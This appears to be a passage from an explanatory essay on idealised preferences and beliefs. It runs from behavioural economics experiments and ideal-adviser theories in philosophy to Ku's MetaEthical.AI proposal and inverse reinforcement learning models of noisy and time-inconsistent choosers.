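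They also ask what mistake the woman is supposed to have made. She chooses as if she thought a 99% chance was 91%, but the experimenter has told her the real figure, and she would repeat it if asked. Expected utility theory roughly predicts what people choose, but that doesn't show that they choose by calculating expected utilities and getting the probabilities wrong. If she never attempted the calculation, she didn't make a mistake in it.

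Bleichrodt and his co-authors admit that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, and they partly defend their method as the best a doctor can do with poor data. Infante and colleagues accept this more modest use, which they call *regularisation*. They compare it to what an economist does when she needs one address for every worker and has to pick one for people with two homes. A doctor who regularises her patient's answers is using the ideal as a standard, and she can do so without believing that the patient already had the resulting preferences.

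### Finding the mistake

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and decided at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups faced the same outcomes, since each student would leave with either the mug or the money. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. We therefore have grounds to think something has gone wrong, but not to say whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

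Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found a similar problem when they asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier. The researchers held the delivery time constant, so it doesn't explain the difference. How hungry you are today is a bad reason for choosing next week's snack. But hungry people may exaggerate the pleasure of a Mars bar, or people who have just had lunch may underrate it.

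Infante and colleagues contrast these cases with household energy. Several suppliers may sell the same gas or electricity under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake because the product is the same and almost everyone would rather pay less for it. The tariffs can also be ranked by the size of the bill, whatever the customer thinks, whereas there is no such independent ranking of apples and Mars bars.

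Like the tariffs, the doctor's belief about how common the disease is can be compared with a true figure. For such cases, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have proposed inferring a person's beliefs from her bets, comparing them with the actual frequencies, and working out what she would have chosen if her beliefs had been correct. If our doctor bets as though 29% of the patients in the waiting room have the disease, they would replace this with the true figure, 1%, and leave her values unchanged. She would then prescribe much milder drugs after a positive test.

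That result makes clear what it means to say that she would treat her patients differently if she knew better. But Kőszegi and Rabin's method first attributes the wrong prior to her, then takes the correct one from the medical records. The method therefore supports the ideal as counterfactual and counts against the ideal as possessed. It also doesn't tell us how to correct someone's values. If the gambler knows the odds and still cares more about winning than about her children's home, there are no records to check her values against.

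### The agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues think that purification makes sense only if we model a human being as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. In this model, the agent knows what it wants and reasons without error, while the shell brings it information, does its calculations and carries out its decisions. Inattention, limited intelligence and weak will are faults in the shell, and purification is an attempt to see past them to the agent within.

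The critics acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to Hausman, that no economist believes people literally contain an inner rational agent. They use the term to mean only a supposed capacity to reach consistent preferences by error-free reasoning. They object that nobody has described this reasoning or shown that people have the capacity. Psychologists can explain why shoppers favour prominently displayed goods by describing how a display directs attention. The same explanation covers every layout, and labelling one distribution of attention correct and the rest mistaken adds nothing to it.

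Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, the slow and reflective part of our thinking, and the shell with the fast and automatic System 1. System 2 evolved later, they reply, and seems mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty. We have no reason to assume that System 2 could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

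They also doubt that perfect reasoning would be enough. Imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit from the cafeteria counter depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing everything ever published. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. Which is better for him overall may still be undetermined, because no known formula converts health and enjoyment into a single quantity. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination to take whichever is at the front.

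If a fully rational agent must have a complete ranking of his options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap in Joe's ranking by inventing a preference, perhaps at random. It would be strange to say that this preference was already latent in Joe.

This argument shows that a latent preference need not exist, though one may sometimes exist, and Hausman answered with such a case. His Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude from these ordinary facts that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that Joe would choose the fruit if he were fully rational. We don't have to assume that anything inside Joe has already weighed everything up.

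In reply, Infante and colleagues suppose that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he is hungry and looking at the cake, he decides that this is an occasion for spontaneity. Later, when he is no longer hungry, he sees his waistline in the mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had been short of money for the cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. To say that he really prefers fruit, we would have to decide that his judgment at the mirror reflects his true self and his judgment in the cafeteria doesn't. We could ask Joe which one does, but his answer might also depend on where we asked him.

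The added detail makes this Joe different from Hausman's, and real people may resemble either. If Joe thinks as he reaches for the cake that he shouldn't, or has asked his colleagues to keep him away from the dessert counter, Hausman's description fits him better. The same is true of a gambler who has asked the casino to bar her. But inconsistent choices alone don't support that description.

### Tidying up instead of looking inside

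The philosopher Lukas Beck defines purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes met the requirements of structural rationality and otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual attitudes. The definition doesn't mention an inner agent, and it doesn't matter how she formed her attitudes. Beck compares purification to cleaning up a room, whereas on the inner-agent model it is more like peeling an onion.

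Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes he has to choose the fruit to do so and that the choice is up to him, but he intends to take the cake. He is incoherent in the same way as the man who won't get on his bike to buy groceries. Replacing his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit removes the conflict, so fruit is his purified preference.

But Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. That is a single change too, and it makes cake his purified preference. Polus had a similar choice when Socrates caught him in a contradiction. Beck suggests breaking such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, for instance that health usually is. This suits his purpose, because he treats preferences as evidence about a person's welfare and is willing to combine them with other evidence. It is less useful for finding out what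 Joe himself wants, because health can be good for Joe without his wanting it more than cake.

Beck's purified preferences are those a more coherent version of the person would have, so the ideal is again a counterfactual. It is also limited, because it only requires coherence. A coherent gambler would still bet the rent money, and a coherent doctor from the specialist hospital would keep her prior of 29%.

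### Preferences formed on the spot

Purification could not work if people had no preferences until someone asked for them. Many psychologists think this is often the case, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic collected much of this research in *The Construction of Preference* (2006). On this view, people work out an overall attitude to their options only when they have to choose, and how they do so depends on the task. For example, people sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher price on the other when asked separately what each is worth to them, and neither question is obviously the biased one.

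Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested how far an irrelevant number could shift what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The answers had consequences, since each student had a chance of actually buying one of the products on the terms they had given.

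Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

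Unfamiliarity with the product does not seem to explain such results. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked for the lowest payment each person would accept to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60, even though everyone had already heard the noise.

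Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the first experiment. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found no significant effect for any of six products. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three new experiments and combined their results with the earlier ones. They concluded that the effect is real but varies considerably in size between studies. It was larger when the irrelevant numbers fell within the range of prices people found plausible.

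These results also make consistent choices harder to interpret. Suppose a woman prefers a rare wine to an ordinary one but has only a rough idea of what she would pay, between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Asked whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25, she says yes for no particular reason. If she remembers her answer and wants to be consistent, she then has to value the rare wine at more than $25. An economist who saw only her later choices would find consistent preferences with nothing to purify, even though she had no exact dollar values before the first question and a different question might have produced different ones.

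### Wants that come before preferences

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether economists can respect people's own judgement without assuming that they have consistent but hidden ("latent") preferences. She argues that writers on latent preferences switch between two meanings of the term. If latent preferences are actual states of mind that fail to show in behaviour, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible because people who choose Gambles 1 and 4 don't seem weak-willed. If latent preferences are only those a person would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. Someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read or learn, but learning may still be in her interest today.

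Thoma's solution starts with people's *direct desires* for features of their options, such as taste, health and low cost. These desires are more basic than preferences, which people form by weighing them against one another. A preference can then be mistaken by the person's own standard if she has misjudged which option serves her desires. But desires are often vague, and there may be several acceptable ways to weigh them, so Joe may take the cake one day and the fruit another without being wrong either time.

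She thinks that a method by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel fits this picture. An economist using it records what a person chooses in many situations, noting details such as the layout of the counter. The economist discards clear mistakes, then counts one option as better for the person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim later proposed that a choice is mistaken if the person misunderstood their options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and would have chosen differently had they understood them correctly.

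Suppose one student had both of the median valuations from the mug experiment. She would take the mug over $2 and $9 over the mug whether she was choosing or selling, so those rankings stand. At $5 she would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as a seller. Neither choice rests on a misunderstanding, so Bernheim and Rangel's method gives no ranking between the mug and $5. Thoma thinks this result is accurate, because the student's desires are not precise enough to rank the two. By contrast, a customer who picks an expensive energy tariff because she misread the price list has made a mistake by Bernheim's test, and the economist can discard her choice.

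Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, goes further. He would stop ranking options by what people want and judge policies by whether they give people more to choose from. Thoma replies that his criticisms defeat only theories that assign everyone a complete set of latent preferences, and that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives them. But she concedes that if we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't clear why we should overrule them when they are wrong about how to get it.

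Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that economists can't avoid making value judgements of their own. Suppose an economist holds that whatever Joe chooses is best for him, and also that the layout of a counter can't change what is best for him. If Joe's choice changes with the layout, she has to give up one of these principles, and she can't tell from the data which one. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would weaken the first, so that we defer to a person's choice only if she is aware of any irrelevant influences on it. But even awareness may not be enough, since an addict can be aware of a craving that he wishes he could resist.

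Thoma's account lets us say something definite about the gambler in some cases. Suppose she bets the rent because she thinks her number is due, although she has enough information to see that past spins don't matter. If she would otherwise have gone home, the bet is a mistake by Bernheim's test, partly because of her own desire for her children's security. But if she understands the odds and weighs the thrill against the rent differently at the table and at breakfast, there may be no fact about which she really prefers. She can care about her children in both places without that settling what she should do with the money.

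## What the agent would believe and want if it were ideal

On Thoma's account, a gambler who understands the odds may have no definite preference between placing the bet and paying the rent. Many moral philosophers would still look for an answer by asking what she would want if she were better informed and more rational. Beck's purified preferences need only be coherent, but *ideal-adviser theories* imagine a counterpart of the gambler who knows everything relevant and reasons without error. According to these theories, what is good for the gambler, or what she has reason to do, is whatever this counterpart would want for her.

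### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is homesick and, without realizing it, dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so these are good for Lonnie and the milk is not.

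Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he wants for himself. These wants can differ greatly. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information there is, so he doesn't want more, but he may well want Lonnie to look for some.

According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give this advice. If Lonnie ignores it, he will feel worse whatever he believes. The advice can also influence him through his own doubts. People who wonder whether something they want is really good for them often suspect that they know too little, or that one attractive feature has captivated them. Learning that they would still want it with full information would ease that worry, and learning that they wouldn't would strengthen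 it. Railton admits that a stronger worry might not remove the desire.

### Smith and Lewis on ideal conditions

*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) discusses theories that explain value by what we would favour under suitable conditions. Michael Smith later developed his version into a theory of reasons. *Swimming Upstream*, which rejects this theory, summarises it as the view that to say someone has a reason to do something is just to say that her ideally rational self would want her to do it.

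Smith wanted a tighter link between judgments of desirability and motivation than Railton did. In the symposium, he argues that someone who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. His argument starts from deliberation, in which we judge how desirable our options are in order to choose one. If a person could coherently think "yes, this is desirable, but so what?", it is hard to see what further thought could move her. Adding a general desire to do desirable things only postpones the difficulty, because we would then have to ask how that desire is connected with her judgments. Smith allows that people who are exhausted, ill or in despair may see clearly what would be good but be unable to bring themselves to care. He counts them as irrational in the limited sense that such states would not interfere with a perfectly rational agent's thinking.

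The philosopher Philippa Foot's work suggests a reply. A person can know that etiquette requires her to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and not care. To connect judgment with motivation, Smith needs to show that judging something desirable is unlike recognising a rule of etiquette. On his theory of reasons, if the gambler believes that her fully rational self would want her to take the rent home, and she has no inclination to do so, her attitudes clash by a standard she has applied to herself. The clash depends on her belief about what her ideal self would want. If she believes it would want her to bet, she may be mistaken, but she isn't irrational in this way.

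In the introduction to *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) describes a related theory by Bernard Williams, on which an agent's reasons also depend on their idealised desires. The theory covers only agents who can grasp how their actions relate to those desires, so it explains why cats have no reasons of this kind.

Lewis proposed that something of the appropriate kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't want it. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which doesn't require knowing every fact.

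If the security of her children's home is a value in Lewis's sense, the gambler would value it after imagining it vividly enough. If her desires then matched the ones she wanted to have, she would desire it, and if nothing outweighed that desire, she would act on it. Any of these steps can fail, so Lewis's theory allows for a gambler who already wants to want the right thing, and for one who would want to want it only after imagining her children packing their belongings.

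### Comparing every possible life

Lonnie-Plus's task is easy because he has to compare only a few drinks. To say what is best for a person overall, an adviser would have to compare all the lives she could lead, knowing what each would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati (1995) argue that nobody, however intelligent, could do this.

One of Sobel's examples is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, an adviser must know what each is like for someone who has never kissed anyone. After one or two, she can no longer find out. We could imagine erasing her memory after each kiss, but she would still have to recall them all at the end to rank them. She would then be judging as someone with experience of many kisses, and her judgments might conflict with those she made along the way.

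Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, contrasts choosing a life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others would make her a different sort of person than a life of resolute obtuseness would. Normally, a person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already the right sort of person for it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

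Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also suggests that the problem might not arise if "full information" meant only what the person herself is *capable* of knowing. Railton had suggested building up to the ideal in small steps. We can say fairly confidently how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned about milk, and we could then add more facts one at a time. This would lead to a definite result if the order of the steps made no difference, which Railton called "a big 'if'".

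These replies are most convincing for small corrections. To advise the gambler about tonight's bet, her counterpart needs to know what losing the rent is like and what winning is like, and most adults can imagine both reasonably well. The objection is much stronger against the claim that each person has a complete set of ideal final values covering every life she might have led.

### Whether the adviser is still the same person

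A counterpart with more knowledge and experience may also care about different things. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a mathematical problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

Railton avoids this by asking what the informed self wants for the labourer. Shemmer objects that people can want things for others for reasons unrelated to the others' good. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often just because he himself likes a clean path. The informed self therefore needs a standard for turning his own tastes into good advice for someone else. We can't stipulate that he is benevolent, because being benevolent means trying to promote a person's well-being, and well-being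 is what the theory was meant to define. In another example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, and the actual self can reasonably refuse.

Rosati's version of the worry concerns motivation, because she thinks what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts people to hear about their faults. But a person with no empathy may disregard the adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want it. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care about their adviser's wishes.

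Rosati herself grants that the adviser need not be the same person as the agent in the ordinary sense. The adviser's reactions can carry authority if they address the concerns that made us seek a wider view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's motivations can include her ideals about what kind of person to be, in which case the adviser starts partly from those ideals. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, also defends the adviser, arguing that its advice depends so much on the actual agent's psychology that it can yield only reasons that connect with her motivation.

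If the gambler has asked a casino to bar her, she already gives some authority to the person she is when she is calm. She would recognize herself in a counterpart who differed from her mainly in being calm and knowing the odds. But if she despises caution and has never regretted a bet, her friends would need some other reason to say that the counterpart's opinion should matter to her.

### Why idealise?

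Suppose the gambler has a coherent adviser whom she recognises as herself. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why the adviser's desires should count for more than the gambler's actual ones. We might replace a watch's battery before relying on it, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it were three o'clock *because* the watch showed three, a watch with a dying battery would be just as right as one with a new battery. Many ideal-adviser theories hold that the adviser's desires make things good, rather than just detecting what is good. According to Enoch, these theories have no obvious reason to prefer improved desires, except that relying on actual desires leads to conclusions we find implausible.

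Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealising, even though he had attacked the idea of full information fifteen years earlier. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers clean her palate between flavours and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They want her to respond to what each flavour is really like, and they needn't know or assume which one she ought to prefer. In the same way, Sobel says, idealising gives a person an accurate forecast of her options. If a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, but the marriage would be miserable, she wants the marriage as she imagines it, not as it would be.

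Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute continues. Railton may have another reply, since in his theory the facts about Lonnie's dehydration explain the advice, not the reverse. That makes Lonnie-Plus more like the watch. But Enoch could still ask what makes those facts count in favour of clear fluids, if not how Lonnie-Plus would respond to them.

Sobel's reply works best when the actual desire depends on a mistake about the thing desired, as with Lonnie or a gambler who thinks her number is due. It works less well for someone who knows exactly what losing the rent would be like and wants to bet anyway, because her forecast is already accurate.

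Sobel adds that our informed desires are, in a sense, what we "really want", but his own examples show that we may not have these desires yet. Someone who has never tasted pineapple might love it if she tried it. In that case, pineapple would be good for her by Sobel's standard, even though she has no desire for it now. He also accepts that we can sensibly say an uninformed person desires what she mistakenly longs for.

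### Beliefs the agent would have

Beliefs can have ideal counterparts too. Railton offers a comparison with radioactive decay. Suppose an expert who knew the laws of physics and all the relevant conditions would assign a probability of one in five to a certain rate of decay in a lump of uranium. If there are objective probabilities, the physical facts explain why the expert would choose that figure, not the other way round. A visitor to the laboratory who has never thought about uranium has no credence about its decay rate, even though there is a definite fact about what hers would be if she had full information.

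Jago distinguishes an agent's commitments from her beliefs, and these commitments are closer to her present state of mind. He treats them as an upper limit on what she believes and the judgments she actually makes as the lower limit.

Jago can't use classical logic to set the limit, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. If the gambler thought both that past spins matter and that they don't, she would be committed to every incorrect figure for the odds as well as the correct one. Classical logic would also commit a person who has decided what to have for tea to countless unrelated statements. Jago therefore uses a logic that tolerates some contradiction and requires conclusions to be relevant to what they follow from. But an agent who started with the wrong figures may not be committed to the right ones, just as the doctor from the specialist hospital isn't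 committed to a prior of 1%.

Even if she can't work out what an ideal agent would believe, the doctor can have an opinion about it. In *Whose expected value?*, Jesse Clifton builds a principle called *Ideal Reflection* on this. He noticed that members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, often speak of "the" expected value of a charitable project, although expected values depend on someone's credences. Clifton suggests that they could mean the expected value an ideal agent would assign, given the same evidence as ours but vastly greater powers of reasoning. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y, such as the good that two projects would do, his principle says that we should have

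E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E\*[X]] > E[E\*[Y]].

Here E is our expectation and E\* is the ideal agent's, which we don't know. In words, we should expect X to be larger than Y exactly when we expect the ideal agent's estimate of X to be larger than its estimate of Y.

The principle extends an older one, under which someone who knows what her future self will believe should believe it now. But a future self may have new evidence, while Clifton's ideal agent has only our evidence and uses it better. Lonnie-Plus and the expert on uranium, by contrast, know all the facts.

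Suppose the specialist doctor starts to doubt her prior of 29%. She thinks it 60% likely that an ideal agent with her evidence would allow for how patients got to her hospital and settle on 2%, and 40% likely that it would stay at 29%. If she applies the principle to credences, she should adopt the weighted average, 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 29%, or 12.8%. Deferring to the ideal agent in this way may be her best response to her doubts, but it gives her a credence that she is sure the ideal agent would not have.

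If she were certain that the ideal figure was 2%, the principle would require her to adopt it. She might still expect 29% of her patients to be ill. She would then know what the ideal agent believes without believing it herself, much as a person can know which act is best without being motivated to do it. This is one coherent way for a biased agent to know an ideal credence, but it requires her to have a correct and well-founded belief about that credence, and most people with biased priors have never considered the question.

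Clifton acknowledges that "the ideal" agent is hard to define, since someone has to decide how it chooses its priors. He suspects that people who took the principle seriously would often become far less certain about which projects do more good.

### Ku's method for reading values from a brain

The philosopher June Ku has tried to specify precisely how to find out what a person believes and wants, and then how to work out what they would want if they were more rational. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, is a proposal for giving an artificial intelligence an ethical goal. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines the proposal.

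The first stage looks for the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements, which includes its credences, its utilities and its rules for making decisions. The best candidate does well on several requirements:

- **Matching causes.** We can let the brain run for a moment and then translate its new state into beliefs, desires and decisions, or translate first and let the algorithm run. Both routes must end in the same decision.
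- **Compression.** The algorithm should give a short description of how the brain changes from one state to the next. A gigantic table of brain states, like Blockhead's table of responses, could match the brain perfectly but would shorten nothing.
- **Charity.** As far as possible, the credences should obey the laws of probability, and the decisions should serve the utilities.
- **Ambition.** The algorithm should explain as much as it can. One that accounted only for when the person blinks would not do.

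Charity here means internal consistency and good means-end reasoning, so it doesn't require the right priors or final values. Ku's first stage could therefore assign our doctor a prior of 29%, if that fits her brain best.

The algorithm also contains *higher-order* utilities, which concern what to value and how to decide. The gambler may have a standard such as "don't care about anything I'd be ashamed to explain to my children". In the second stage, Ku asks what utility function the gambler would reach if she made better decisions by such standards and no unrelated influences changed her values along the way. Ku calls this the gambler's *rational utility function*.

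Ku first tried to extract a person's standards and apply them directly, but decided that brains are too messy for this. The current version of the proposal simulates all the ways the person might continue from now on and combines the utility functions the person would end up with. Each possible future gets more weight if it better satisfies the person's own standards, if she remains recognisably the same agent, and if it is more likely to happen.

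Here is a simplified example with three futures and invented scores, which we multiply to get each weight.

| The gambler's future | Meets her standards | Still the same agent | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects, and puts the home first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| Becomes addicted, and puts winning first | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Has a brain injury, and loses interest in both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

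The reflective future has about 86% of the total weight, although addiction is twice as likely. Under Ku's theory, her rational utility function would then put the home first, or nearly so, depending on the rule for combining the three. Ku then combines the rational utility functions of different people to get a goal for the AI.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which closely resembles Ku's theory. Under his proposal, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these idealized wishes agreed. Ku's theory differs mainly in specifying how to find each person's present standards and how to follow them.

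### What counts as a distortion

A commenter on Ku's summary asked how to tell a distortion from a rational change of values, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in someone's values that doesn't come from satisfying her own higher-order standards. Ku expects noise, bias and mere association to count as distortions, but they are not part of the definition. If one of a person's standards loses out to her others, Ku doesn't count that as a distortion, and compares the losing standard to a reason overruled by other reasons.

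The commenter also objected that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, so removing these might leave everyone with the same values. Ku doubts this, because there are probably few norms that all agents share. People have much in common through evolution, but differences in their development and surroundings give them somewhat different standards. Even people with the same standard could reach different results if applying it involved taking their current attitudes into account.

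Unlike judgments about people's "true selves", Ku's definition doesn't rely on the theorist's own tastes. The result depends instead on the person's own standards. If the gambler's strongest higher-order standard is to live dangerously, a growing concern for the rent could count as a distortion. Someone whose standards endorse cruelty would have a cruel rational utility function. Ku intends the theory to be neutral about people's standards, so it doesn't guarantee that their ideal values will be good.

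### What the agent has now

All these theories can describe a flawed agent without contradiction, because they treat the flawed attitudes as those the agent actually has and the ideal attitudes as those the agent would have in a different situation. Lonnie wants milk, but he would want something else if he knew what Lonnie-Plus knows. The doctor's prior is 29%, but it would be 1% if she saw the records. The theories avoid contradiction by dropping the claim that the agent already has the ideal attitudes or knows what they are.

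Some of the ideal agent's attitudes would be mistaken if the actual agent held them. Lonnie-Plus is correctly certain that he has nothing left to learn. If Lonnie were equally certain, he would be wrong, and he might not bother to find out why he felt ill.

The theories do capture some facts about the agent as she is. Lonnie's body needs water now, and Ku's rational utility function starts from standards that already operate in the gambler's brain. If the bet violates one of her standards, her friends can truthfully say that she is falling short of it. But she may never have applied that standard to gambling. In that case, she would come to prefer taking the rent home if she were ideal, but she hasn't been ignoring that preference, because she doesn't have it yet.

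## Inferring values from behaviour with a model of error

Ku's proposal assumes a complete causal model of a person's brain, which nobody has. Researchers who want a machine to learn what people value usually have only a record of what people did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer values from such a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The machine then uses trial and error to learn a *policy*, or rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher observes a policy and looks for the reward function that best explains it.

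Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that it is useful for tasks that people can easily demonstrate but nobody knows how to score, such as cleaning a table. In chess, by contrast, a program can earn 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

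To infer values from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. If the gambler's planner is perfect and she knows the odds, she must value the bet more than the rent, but she may not if her planner has some known flaw.

### Perfect choosers and noisy ones

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent plans perfectly, so no available action is better than the one it takes. One problem with this assumption is that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because an agent that wanted nothing would be equally content with every action. Another is that a single mistake is enough to rule out the agent's true values. If a driver misses her turn on the way home, an observer who assumes perfect planning has to conclude that she wanted to take the longer route.

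Later researchers mostly assumed *noisy rationality*, under which an agent is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

chance of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 1, an agent with β at 0 picks each half the time. With β at 1 it picks the better option 73% of the time, and with β at 3, 95% of the time. The agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With β at 1, it picks an option that is worse by 4 only about 2% of the time.

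Noise in a person's choices can help an observer infer how strong her preferences are. If a perfect chooser always takes tea over coffee, we learn that she prefers tea, but not by how much. If a noisy chooser with a β of 1 takes tea 73% of the time, we can infer that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfect choosers from its framework. But the noisy chooser's choices determine only the product of β and her values, a trade-off like the one in our doctor's case. An observer who wrongly assumed a β of 2 would estimate all her values at half their size, but would still rank them correctly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of a task, because a person demonstrating the task may attend closely to one feature and neglect another.

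Economists arrived at the same formula from a different assumption. They suppose, as Rawat and Rust explain, that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices only look random because they depend partly on things the observer can't see. So we can't tell from the formula whether an odd choice is a mistake. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may omit something the doctor saw, which can make a nearly optimal treatment look like a poor one. They calculate the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. We would want to rule out this explanation of our doctor's prescriptions before concluding that she had a biased prior.

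Both the perfect and the noisy model use the ideal as a standard, and the agent may turn out to want something terrible.

### A smoker who means to quit

Suppose that smoking a cigarette gives an agent 6 units of value now and takes away 10 one step later, while abstaining gives it nothing. In total, smoking is worth −4. But this agent cares less about later gains and losses, and divides each by 1 plus its delay. This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists and economists use to explain temptation and procrastination.

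At the moment of choice, the agent sees a net gain of 6 − 10/2 = 1, so with β at 1 it smokes 73% of the time. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and ignores discounting will infer that smoking is worth +1 to the agent. The observer will predict the rate of smoking exactly but will mistake a total value of −4 for a positive one. Noise alone cannot explain the smoking, since an agent that valued smoking at −4 and didn't discount would smoke only about 2% of the time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a similar warning about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

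Nine steps before it can smoke, the same agent plans to abstain, because it weighs the pleasure at 6/10 = 0.60 and the harm at 10/11, or about 0.91. One step before, the figures are 3 and 3.33, so it still plans to abstain. It changes its mind only when it can smoke immediately.

An observer who knows exactly how the agent discounts still can't tell from its smoking whether it would be better off abstaining. The 73% shows only that the pleasure minus half the cost equals 1. A pleasure of 6 and a cost of 10 would fit, and so would a pleasure of 1 and no cost, but the agent would be better off abstaining only in the first case. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. If an agent discounts in any way other than by a constant percentage per step, its behaviour generally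 isn't enough to identify the best policy for it.

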